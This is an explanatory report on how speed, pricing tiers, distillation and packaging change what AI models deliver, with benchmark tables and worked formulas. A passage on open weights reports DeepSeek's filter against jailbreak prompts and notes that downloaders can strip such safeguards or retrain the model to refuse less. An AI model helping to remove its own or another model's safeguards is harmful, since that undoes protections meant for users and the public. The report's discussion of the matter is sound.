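Spark is harder to judge. It was much faster than the full model, but Goedecke notes in a correction that Cerebras was already running another large model, GLM-4.7, at 1,000 tokens per second. Spark therefore raised the best score available at very short deadlines only if it beat GLM-4.7 at some kind of task. Cerebras (2026) said only that Spark gave more capable answers than OpenAI's older GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Spark also had no public price per token at launch, so it can hardly be compared at a fixed budget. OpenAI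 did say that GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, still produced the cheapest tokens for general use.

The clearest technical advance in either launch was in the software around OpenAI's model. While working on Spark, OpenAI's engineers cut the overhead of each exchange between the user's computer and OpenAI's servers by 80% and halved the time to the first token. OpenAI planned to extend the new connection to all its models, which would make them respond faster without making them less capable.

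### The price of speed in late 2026

The premium for fast service has fallen considerably. Mercer reports in *Claude Opus 4.8 pricing* that Anthropic cut the price of fast mode from six times the standard price to twice the standard price with that model. By late November, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed fast mode for Claude Opus 5.5 at $40 per million output tokens, 73% less than Opus 4.6 cost in fast mode in February. The advertised speedup was still up to 2.5 times. As with OpenAI's price cut for o3, outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from engineering.

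Anthropic and OpenAI both charge half price for batch jobs, which customers submit without expecting an immediate answer. The table gives prices per million output tokens from Anthropic's November price list and OpenAI's September list.

| Model | Batch | Standard | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $10 | $20 | $40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $20 | $40 | $80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $25 | $50 | $100 |

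To work out who should pay for speed, Erdil assumes that a token's value to a customer is proportional to its speed raised to some power. At six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed, fast mode was worth buying only if that power was about two or more, so that doubling the speed made a token about four times as valuable or more. At twice the standard price, it is worth buying even for a customer who values tokens in proportion to their speed. Erdil found that a power of about three best fitted the offers on the market in 2024, but those were for slower services, and customers may not value further gains as highly.

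Opus 5.5 in fast mode has the same input and output token prices as the stronger Fable 5.2 in standard mode, so Anthropic's customers can spend the same money on a faster model or a more capable one. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the gain is mainly in tokens per second, not in the time to the first token, so a customer who needs short replies quickly may notice little difference.

Very high speed no longer requires a weaker model, either. OpenAI's Ultrafast tier runs the unchanged GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips at up to 750 tokens per second, according to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026). It also runs GPT-6 Astra on Nvidia GPUs at up to eight times that model's standard speed, according to Harris's *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (2026).

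## What speed adds to what a model can do

Ultrafast runs GPT-5.6 Sol faster without changing the model, so it shows the effect of speed unusually clearly. OpenAI opened it to a small group of customers in August 2026. It generates up to 750 tokens per second, about 14 times the standard speed, so the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second.

### Why 14 times the speed made work 5.6 times as fast

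Cerebras ran two tests. In the first, the fast model answered the 2,500 expert-level questions in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in 11 hours and 11 minutes, an average of 16 seconds each (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*). Claude Fable 5 reached comparable accuracy but took seven times as long, at 78 hours and 27 minutes, or 113 seconds per question. But the two models ran in different software and may have written different amounts of reasoning, so the test doesn't show how much of the time difference came from faster generation.

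The second test is better controlled, though it also comes from a company that sells speed. Cerebras ran GPT-5.6 Sol in both modes on GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable office work, with the same software and reasoning effort. Ultrafast mode finished 5.6 times as fast, with no loss of quality.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, explains why the gain was 5.6-fold and not 14-fold. If a fraction *f* of the original time goes to something that becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

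1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. With *s* = 14 and an overall gain of 5.6, *f* is about 88%. Suppose a task used to take 100 minutes, of which the model spent 88.5 generating tokens. At 14 times the speed, the 88.5 minutes shrink to 6.3. The other 11.5 minutes, which go to things like running tools and sending data, stay the same, so the task now takes 17.8 minutes. Even an infinitely fast model would need those 11.5 minutes, which limits the gain to 8.7-fold. The 88% is only an estimate, because 14 is the highest speedup OpenAI advertises. If the average in this test was 10, token generation took 91% of the original time.

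Agents that work with long texts may gain less from speed. *tok/s Is the Most Deceptive Performance Metric in Agentic Scenarios*, a programmer's blog post, compares the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on a local workstation and on Cerebras chips. Cerebras advertised about 1,500 tokens per second, nearly 15 times the 102 the programmer measured locally. In real coding work, the Cerebras version was only 3.5 times as fast, even excluding the time tools took to run. The model often had to read more than 50,000 tokens before it wrote anything, and the typical wait for the first token was about a second on both systems. The Cerebras figure is rough because it comes from only 28 replies. The agent also sent its whole history again at every step, and at the higher speed it hit the service's limit on tokens per minute after about 65 seconds.

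### When speed does more than save waiting

If a lawyer starts a job in the evening and reads the result the next morning, it makes no difference whether the model finishes at 8 p.m. or at midnight. Speed matters more when there is a deadline. One of OpenAI's suggested uses for Ultrafast is finding the cause of a system failure during an outage. Suppose the outage will do serious damage after 20 minutes and the standard model needs 40 minutes to find the cause. With the 5.6-fold speedup from GDPval, Ultrafast would find it in about 7 minutes, leaving about 13 for the repair. But the speedup gets the diagnosis done in time only if the standard model would need between 20 and 112 minutes, since standard mode is fast enough for shorter jobs and even Ultrafast is too slow for longer ones.

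Speed also matters when each step depends on the one before. OpenAI's researchers often start a batch of experiments at night and review the results in the morning. According to OpenAI, Ultrafast is beginning to let them fit several rounds into one working day. Ten rounds that build on each other would take ten days at one per night, but two days at five per day. A team with only a week could finish the series only with the fast model, even though the slow one could do every round. *Why the AI Race Shifted to Speed* (Cerebras, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI development itself. The gain shrinks if the experiments take hours to run, because a faster model doesn't shorten them.

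The third case is work where a person and a model take turns. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) cites a study in which people following step-by-step guidance worked 12% slower when the instructions lagged by 1.65 seconds, and 26% slower when they lagged by 3 seconds. It also cites evidence that programmers accepted more of an AI tool's suggestions when these appeared sooner. With longer delays, people turn to something else. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er said that tasks that used to take a couple of minutes now finish before there is time to switch to other work. The quotation comes from a product announcement, but it fits the studies.

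### Why more copies cannot replace a faster one

A company that finds the standard model too slow could run many copies of it in parallel. This works well for summarising ten million contracts, because no summary depends on another, but badly for debugging a program when each test result determines what to test next.

Let *W* be the total work in a job and *D* its longest chain of dependent steps, both measured in tokens. If *n* copies each write *v* tokens per second, the job takes at least

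max(*W*/(*n* · *v*), *D*/*v*)

seconds. Adding copies reduces only the first term. The table gives the shortest possible times for a job of 10 million tokens in which the longest chain is 1 million tokens.

| Copies | 54 tokens per second | 750 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 10 | 5.1 hours | 22 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5.1 hours | 22 minutes |

When each step of a job depends on the one before, a single fast copy finishes sooner than a thousand slow ones. A fast copy can also replace several slow ones on independent jobs, because a model that is 14 times as fast can do 14 of them one after another in the time a slow copy needs for one.

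Copies can partly get around the limit by preparing for every outcome. If a test has three possible results, three copies can each work out the next step for one of them before the test ends. But looking ten steps ahead this way would take 59,049 copies, and nearly all their work would be wasted.

Speed also limits what repeated attempts can achieve under a deadline. A standard copy of GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 194,000 tokens in an hour. If every route to a solution takes 500,000 tokens of consecutive reasoning, even a million standard copies won't solve the problem within the hour, while one copy in Ultrafast could finish in about 11 minutes.

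### Experiments with a running clock

Most benchmarks don't count the time a model takes to work out its answer. Since 2025, several research groups have built tests that do, and faster models have often beaten stronger ones on them.

In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of different sizes play each other at the fighting game Street Fighter, with 40 matches per pair. They also built a stock-trading simulation in which faster agents got better prices. The models in the table all store their weights in 8 bits, so they differ mainly in size.

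| Task | Parameters | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 142 ms | Rating −1.25 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 222 ms | Rating 2.19 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 394 ms | Rating −0.44 |
| Trading | 7 billion | 394 ms | 12.9% loss in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 801 ms | 23.1% gain in a day |

In the game, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than both the larger, slower model and the smallest, fastest one. Its 8-bit version also won 72.5% of its matches against its 16-bit version, which took 349 milliseconds to respond. Halving the number of bits usually does little harm to quality, so the faster responses probably explain most of those wins. Below about 200 milliseconds, speed stopped helping because the game can't process actions any faster.

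In the trading simulation, the largest model performed best even though it was the slowest. The simulation used one day of prices for two stocks, so its percentages are weak evidence about real markets.

A model can also be slow because it reasons at length before it acts. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with V3, a model from the same company that answers without long reasoning. In the three games it used, the model had to cross a busy road, steer a snake towards food or cook with a partner. In one experiment, the game moved on every six minutes whether or not the model had chosen an action. On a scale from 0 to 1, V3 scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57 in the three games, and R1 scored 0.12, 0.04 and 0.00. R1 did very well with enough time, averaging 0.92 when the game moved on after every 32,000 tokens the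 model wrote, but it averaged 0.05 when the game moved on after every 4,000.

*Beyond Scaling* (2026) found a similar reversal between two versions of Qwen3-30B. In real-time play, the quick version finished nearly 200 rating points ahead of the version that reasons first. The problem also appears outside games. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) tested agents on simulated smartphone tasks, such as ordering a cab if colleagues have not replied within three minutes. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks.

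The models of late 2026 have the same weakness. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1 Sol with Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a list of options instead of writing text. Sol took about 19 seconds to respond and Jev about half a second. Both played six games, including Mario, Snake and Tetris, from text descriptions. Sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each response, but when they kept running, it averaged 1.51 points out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51. Jev also cost about 1 cent per task, compared with 51 cents for Sol.

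### How much of the failure is slowness

Researchers can slow down a model's environment to find out how much the model would gain from being faster. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) did this in *Gym-Anything-RT* with 100 small visual games, such as entering a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting in the study, solved 9% of the games at normal speed, 17% at a quarter of that speed, 48% at a sixteenth and 57% at a sixty-fourth. It solved 75% when the games paused until it acted.

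Slowing a game 16-fold has roughly the same effect as making the whole agent 16 times as fast. If Ultrafast made everything Astra does eight times as fast, Astra would probably solve between 17% and 48% of these games. The real gain would be smaller because Ultrafast speeds up only token generation, and the agent also needs time to process each screenshot (Amdahl's law).

Extra reasoning made little difference unless Astra had time for it. At normal speed, Astra solved 8% of the games at low reasoning effort and 9% at the higher setting. In the paused games, it solved 58% and 75%. So a faster model can raise a user's score both by acting sooner and by fitting more reasoning into the time available.

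### When the slower model still wins

Speed may not help a model that gets the answer wrong. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning a live auction or buying a ticket before time runs out. Claude Opus 5 solved 70% of the tasks when the clock stopped for each response and 14% when it kept running, so slowness hurt performance here too. But GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all three attempts on 36% of the tasks, while the much faster Jev did so on only 8%.

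People succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the games, compared with 31.7% for the best AI agent. On the web tasks, people succeeded only 7.3% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Astra. Tang and colleagues suggest that the human participants needed longer to understand unfamiliar rules. A capable model can have enough time to respond to a web page that changes every few seconds, but may be too slow for a falling block in Tetris.

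Lin and Wang's benchmark makes it possible to estimate where the advantage changes hands. They studied software that keeps applying a model's latest decision until a new one arrives. In a call centre, for instance, a model might decide whether to stop the recording while a customer reads out card details. If its decision comes two seconds late, the system records two seconds of card numbers. Suppose the correct decision changes every *τ* seconds on average, and a model takes *L* seconds to respond and is right a fraction *U* of the time. As long as *L* is shorter than each interval between changes, the correct decision is in force for roughly

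*U* · (1 − *L*/*τ*)

of the time. Astra at low reasoning effort was right 99.9% of the time when nobody counted the delay, and it typically took 2.35 seconds. Jev was right 62.4% of the time and took 0.23 seconds. If the correct decision changes every five seconds, the formula gives 53% for Astra and 60% for Jev. If it changes every ten seconds, Astra leads by 76% to 61%. They are level at about six seconds.

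The measured results follow this pattern. Across speeds from two updates a second to one every eight seconds, Lin and Wang found that the correct decision was in force 58.5% of the time with Jev and 49.5% with Astra. At one update every eight seconds, Astra did best of the main models tested, at 87.5%. According to the formula, an Astra that gave the same answers in 0.3 seconds would reach 94% even when the correct decision changes every five seconds. That would be far better than either existing model, without any improvement in judgement.

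### Doing the slow work in advance

A model can also meet a deadline without generating tokens faster, by writing code that acts between its responses. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra write and run code, its score on the live games rose from 9% to 31%. Astra wrote scripts that found the moving keys and clicked them within 200 milliseconds, without waiting for Astra's next response. This required strong programming skills, and the weaker GPT-6 Luna rose only from 1% to 5%.

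A strong model can also help a fast one between games. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol study Jev's failures, test corrections in paused games, and write instructions for Jev to follow. Two rounds of this raised Jev's average from 13.51 to 24.19, and Jev still played alone.

Developers can also train a model to work under time pressure. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model on the games Frogger and Snake, which kept running while it reasoned. The model received new information as it reasoned, and the time between moves was gradually shortened. On the Snake tasks used in training, it scored 0.85 at the fastest setting, compared with 0.02 for a version trained in games that paused. The hardware was no faster, so a release can improve what users get at a short deadline without generating tokens faster.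 These results come from a small model in simple games and may not carry over to larger models and more varied work.

### A fast human mind and a fast dog

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. He wrote that such a mind running at ten thousand times human speed could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

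Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave a reason to doubt the power of speed in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and implied that it would not. He therefore distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind that runs fast, from a strong form that involves more than speed.

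The two arguments are compatible, because Bostrom starts with a human mind, while Vinge's example starts with a dog's. Bostrom treats superior quality of thought as a separate form of superintelligence and accepts that speed may not directly replace it. But he does expect that a fast enough human mind could eventually design a better one, which a dog could not do at any speed.

People still disagree about which of the two a given AI model resembles. Much depends on whether the model can build on its own earlier results. People ten thousand years ago had brains much like ours but no calculus. Their descendants invented it because each generation could record what it learned and correct some of its mistakes, which dogs can't do. A language model can write notes and test its own programs, so in that respect it is more like a person. But it also makes errors. If each step of a 10,000-step argument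 is right with probability 99.9% and the model never notices a mistake, it completes the argument correctly about once in 22,000 attempts, however fast it runs.

In Kang and colleagues' trading results, storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 made both the 14-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter model faster. The larger model's daily gain rose from 17.2% to 23.1%, while the smaller one's loss grew from 3.3% to 12.9%. Kang and colleagues concluded that speed doesn't help a model that makes poor decisions, and may make it lose money faster. The lower precision could also have affected the decisions, so speed may not fully explain the results.

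### What this means for the four tests

The peak test allows unlimited time. If a human-level AI already existed, a version like Bostrom's fast mind, which did a thousand years of work in a day, would therefore raise the peak only on tasks with a built-in deadline, such as live interpreting, even though most people would consider it an important change.

One remedy is to cap the time at a period people could wait, such as a year. At standard speed, GPT-5.6 Sol could write 1.7 billion tokens in a single sequence in that time. A problem that needs 10 billion tokens, each dependent on the ones before it, would take almost six years at that speed but about five months in Ultrafast. Under the capped test, the faster version has a new ability if the model can reason coherently over that many tokens, which no published result has shown.

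Vinge's argument is a good reason to keep the original peak test as well. Greater speed can raise a model's score under a short deadline towards its score with unlimited time, but not above it. In Aggarwal and Welleck's games, Astra failed a quarter of the tasks even with the clock stopped. To solve those, Astra would need better judgement or perhaps more attempts, not just greater speed.

The dominance test doesn't depend on whether speed makes a mind more capable. A model that is only faster still passes if no other model is at least as good, as fast and as cheap. Under the budget test, Ultrafast might be an advance for an engineer during an outage but not for a lawyer who reads the results in the morning. While it was a limited preview, it could move this frontier only for the customers OpenAI had selected.

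On the use test, Bostrom's view suggests that speed brings large gains wherever a model already does the work well but people or deadlines hold it back, while Vinge's suggests little gain where the model's judgement is the obstacle. OpenAI's announcement of Ultrafast cites early customers' impressions as evidence. A developer at the trading firm Jane Street, for example, said the speed made it practical to work alongside the models in a more focused way. Measuring how much more those customers got done would require comparing finished work with and without Ultrafast.

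## Distillation: moving an existing capability into a smaller model

A small model is cheaper and faster to run than a large one, but usually less capable. Distillation reduces this gap in capability by using a large model (the teacher) to help train a small one (the student).

### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

In ordinary training, each example comes with a single correct answer, such as "BMW" for a photo of a BMW. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) pointed out that a trained model's probabilities for the wrong answers are informative too. An image classifier might give a small probability that the BMW is a garbage truck and a far smaller one that it is a carrot. A smaller model trained to reproduce all these probabilities also learns which things resemble each other.

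If the teacher is almost certain of its answer, the other probabilities are too close to zero to affect the student much. Hinton and colleagues therefore even them out with a "temperature", *T*. The teacher computes a score *z*ᵢ for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Normally *T* is 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 5 and 1. At *T* = 1 the probabilities are 99.3%, 0.7% and 0.01%. At *T* = 5 they are 65%, 24% and 11%, so the student gets a much stronger signal about the two wrong answers.

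The student computes its own probabilities *q*ᵢ at the same temperature, and training adjusts its parameters to reduce −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *q*ᵢ, which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the correct answers are known, adding a second term that rewards the student for giving them at *T* = 1 helps. This term usually has a much lower weight. After training, the student runs at *T* = 1.

In a test on handwritten digits, the teacher made 67 errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when distilled. This comparison overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network trained alone had none of the teacher's protections against memorising its examples. In a second, more convincing experiment, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected its tendency to underestimate the probability of 3s, the student recognised 98.6%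 of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

Predicting a token is the same kind of choice for a language model, so the method works at every position in a text. But the developer needs the teacher's probabilities, which commercial APIs rarely provide in full.

### Learning from text and from corrections

In a simpler method, the developer has the teacher write answers, often with its reasoning, and trains the student to predict them token by token. This requires only the teacher's text, so anyone who can buy a model's output can do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on Claude's output this way.

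A student trained only on the teacher's text gets no practice in recovering from mistakes the teacher would not make, so its errors can accumulate from step to step, as *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gives a token a probability of 40% and the teacher gives it 20%, the score is −0.69, and training makes the token less likely.

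A more capable model isn't always better at teaching a smaller one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small student models that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long reasoning. In experiments in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the most capable teacher, a 4-billion-parameter model improved by reinforcement learning, gave much worse guidance than a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

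### The small models that DeepSeek made from R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models distilled from it, which had between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company made the smaller models by training open-weight Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples generated with R1.

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well without a teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, and compared the result with the distilled model of the same size.

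| Benchmark | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model won on every benchmark, and DeepSeek considers distillation the more economical method. But the comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, so this holds only once a teacher exists. The gap was wider for still smaller models. DeepSeek's early attempts to improve a 7-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gain on AIME. A later model of that size, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3%, while the distilled one scored 55.5%.

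Distillation preserved some skills better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, ahead of GPT-4o (9.3%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (16.0%). On the science questions, which need more knowledge, it scored 33.8%, far behind GPT-4o (49.9%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (65.0%). Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

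### What very small students fail to learn

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) followed on-policy distillation more closely, using an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher for three smaller ones. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks for models that reason before answering. "Many attempts" means at least one of 32 or 48 attempts was correct.

| Student | One attempt, before | Many attempts, before | One attempt, after | Teacher, one attempt |
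|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 53.2% | 76.8% | 65.1% | 85.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 35.8% | 66.4% | 39.2% | 85.7% |
| 0.6 billion | 23.8% | 59.1% | 29.4% | 85.7% |

In all 27 combinations of student, benchmark and training method, the distilled student's score on one attempt stayed below what the student could reach in many attempts before distillation. Most of the gain came from problems that the student had solved occasionally and now solved more often. For these students, distillation was therefore much like a price cut that lets users buy more attempts, except that users no longer need a way to pick out the correct one. But the 4-billion-parameter student did seem to gain some new ability on the hardest benchmark, where the share of problems it could solve in many attempts rose from 40% to 70%.

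The students trained to reason at length also began failing to finish their reasoning. Early in training, the share of the smallest student's responses that finished it fell from 58% to 11%. This student often wrote down the correct value and then continued until it reached the token limit. Such a model may be expensive per solved problem even though it is cheap per token. Students that answered directly did not have this problem. The experiment used a small teacher and short training runs, so large developers may get better results.

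### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a model that runs on a home computer to match the best performance of any model. It looked at open-weight models small enough for a single gaming card costing less than $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090. That card can hold a model of roughly 40 billion parameters if each weight takes up about half a byte. Epoch AI fitted one trend line to the best of these models and another to the best models of any kind, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

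The small models were 6.3 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and just over seven months behind on GPQA-Diamond and on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In blind votes by users, they were 12.4 months behind. Epoch AI warns that developers may tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag in the blind votes is consistent with this.

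The estimate also allows for only 8,000 tokens of text. A reasoning model can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, and the stored record of that text takes up memory. By Epoch AI's formula, storing that much would leave room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. The estimate doesn't show how much of the progress was due to distillation, either. Several of the models, including DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, were distilled, but better data and training methods also helped.

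Larger open-weight models have followed the frontier more closely. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models of any size were on average four months behind the best closed models. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the gap in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. But Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kaliaperumal. Even at half a byte each, its weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the gaming card's 32 gigabytes.

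### A cheap model against a recent flagship

GPT-5.6 Luna, at a fifth of GPT-5.5's token price, beat that recent flagship on nine of the 23 benchmarks that Kaliaperumal compared. Seven of the wins came from the ten tests of professional work and tasks for agents. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists 39 results for both models, and Luna leads on 15 of them. These are some of the results:

| Test | Luna | GPT-5.5 |
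|---|---|---|
| Health questions from professionals | 55.7% | 49.5% |
| Long professional tasks (Agents' Last Exam) | 50.3% | 46.9% |
| Software problems (SWE-Bench Pro) | 62.7% | 59.4% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| Research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 58.5% | 72.5% |
| Building software exploits (ExploitBench) | 33.2% | 47.9% |
| Recalling details from texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 41.3% | 81.5% |

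A law firm could switch to Luna for summarising ordinary contracts and lose little, but switching would be a serious mistake if it needed to find one clause in a 300,000-word case file. Cheaper models don't necessarily have this weakness. The mid-priced Terra scored 89.6% on the long-document test at half GPT-5.5's token price. Buyers could easily miss that strength because other options dominated every Terra setting on the combined index.

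The comparison measures how quickly cheap products catch up. It doesn't show how well distillation works, because OpenAI hasn't said whether it distilled Luna from a larger model.

### Whether a student can go beyond its teacher

If a student only copies its teacher, distillation can't advance the absolute capability frontier, because the teacher can already do everything the student can. The results for R1 fit this argument, since all six students scored below R1 on every benchmark DeepSeek reported for them. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI thinks distillation mainly helps companies catch up.

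Developers can also distill several models into one. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues averaged the predictions of ten models and trained a single model, the same size as each of the ten, to match the average. It identified 60.8% of short stretches of sound correctly, compared with 58.9% for a single model trained normally and 61.1% for the ten together. The student was therefore more accurate than a typical member of the group that taught it.

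A developer can also discard the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem in 20% of attempts, and a program can check the answers. If the teacher makes 20 independent attempts at each problem, at least one will almost always be correct. A student trained only on the correct solutions might succeed in 50% of its attempts and be far more useful than its teacher.

A student can also beat a teacher's single attempt by making many attempts. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 83.3% on AIME when it answered each problem 64 times and took the most common answer, against 79.8% for one attempt by R1, a difference of only about one problem in 30. The same voting method raised R1's score to 86.7%. If their answers were equally long, the student's 64 attempts needed perhaps twelve times as much computation as R1's single attempt.

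None of these methods clearly moves the peak, which is the best performance possible on an unlimited budget. With that budget, the teacher could make the same 20 attempts, use the same checker and solve the same problems. Distillation makes this cheaper, so it advances the price-performance frontier. It could also move the peak on tasks with a built-in deadline, because a small student may answer in time when its teacher cannot.

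To raise the peak on other tasks, the student has to solve problems that its teacher couldn't solve in any number of attempts. One way is to continue with reinforcement learning after distillation, which DeepSeek didn't do but expected would improve its students substantially. Another is to use a weaker model's output to train a stronger one. DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers, then used 66,000 of those pairs to train the program that scored R1's helpfulness during reinforcement learning. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models answer general requests, R1 scored 87.6% and V3 scored 70.0%.

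V3's judgements were only one part of R1's training. They also contributed little to R1's mathematics, since an earlier version trained without them scored 77.9% on AIME, almost as high as R1. Still, the example shows that a model's output can help produce a better model. DeepSeek needed at least 264,000 judgements for this step alone, and a cheaper or faster judge would have reduced the expense even if it had no new ability. A small model can therefore contribute to a later advance at the peak without making one itself.

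### What changes when the weights are public

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw the model or add a safeguard to the copies people already have. This permanence also benefits buyers, because if one provider raises its price or stops selling the model, another can offer it. The frontier that customers face is therefore less likely to move backwards.

Users can also remove the protections around the model. On DeepSeek's own service, software checks conversations for risky keywords and sends any matches to V3, which reviews them against written safety rules. In DeepSeek's tests with prompts designed to get around R1's refusals, this filter cut the rate of unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3%, mostly because the service refused to answer. *DeepSeek-R1* recommends that anyone who offers the model to others add a similar filter. People who download R1 can ignore that advice,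 and can also train the model to refuse less often.

Distillation can spread a capability beyond its developer's control even when the developer keeps its weights private. A rival can buy the model's answers, train a student model on them and publish it without the original service's filters. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could prevent this by keeping their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers.

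Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) argues that the short lag of small models matters for regulation, because any frontier ability is likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. Small models are also harder to supervise than large open-weight ones, because people can run them on a home computer. To run a large model like Kimi K3, most people have to rent computers, and the rental company could refuse a suspicious customer.

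### The case for small open models

DeepSeek argues that many people, especially in poorer communities, lack the hardware and electricity that large models need, and that small models give them access. It also wants researchers to be able to study how the models reason. Epoch AI recounts similar arguments by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that open models improve through the work of outside developers, let many people look for safety problems, and protect privacy. A hospital, for instance, could process patient records without sending them to another company. Meta later moved away from releasing open models, though it said it would eventually offer open versions of its newer ones.

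The commercial case is also strong. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that most corporate AI work doesn't need the smartest model. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less. One investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests.

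The cost argument supports cheap models in general, including closed ones such as Luna. Privacy and independent research are better reasons to publish the weights, because an API can't fully provide either. How much risk a release adds depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable and equally small model is already public, withholding another protects almost nobody. Releasing the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability adds more risk, even if closed models have had that ability for a year.

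## Usability: when packaging changes what people get out of a model

A hospital that downloads an open-weight model has the same weights as a specialist laboratory, but its staff may get much worse results. Part of the difference comes from packaging, which includes the interface, the tuning that makes a model easier to use, the tools it can call and the software that manages its work.

### What a model can do and what people get from it

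A model's performance on a task has a ceiling, a tested level and an everyday level. The ceiling is the best result anyone could get with ideal instructions. The tested level is what skilled people get after a reasonable effort, and most benchmark scores are close to it. The everyday level is what ordinary users get. Suppose a model could draft a valid tenancy agreement in 90% of attempts with ideal instructions, 75% when a tester spends a day on the wording, and 30% when a landlord types a single line. A form that asks the landlord for the right details might raise that 30% to 70% without changing the model.

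Nobody can observe the upper limit of what a model can do, because someone may always find a better way to prompt it. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed ways to improve models after their initial training. One of the simplest was to tell a model to think "step by step", which raised scores on many benchmarks. The models could already do this before anyone asked them to, so earlier tests had underestimated them.

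### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, was hard to use because it had only been pretrained, so it processed an instruction as text to continue. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story assignments, as if continuing a page of homework.

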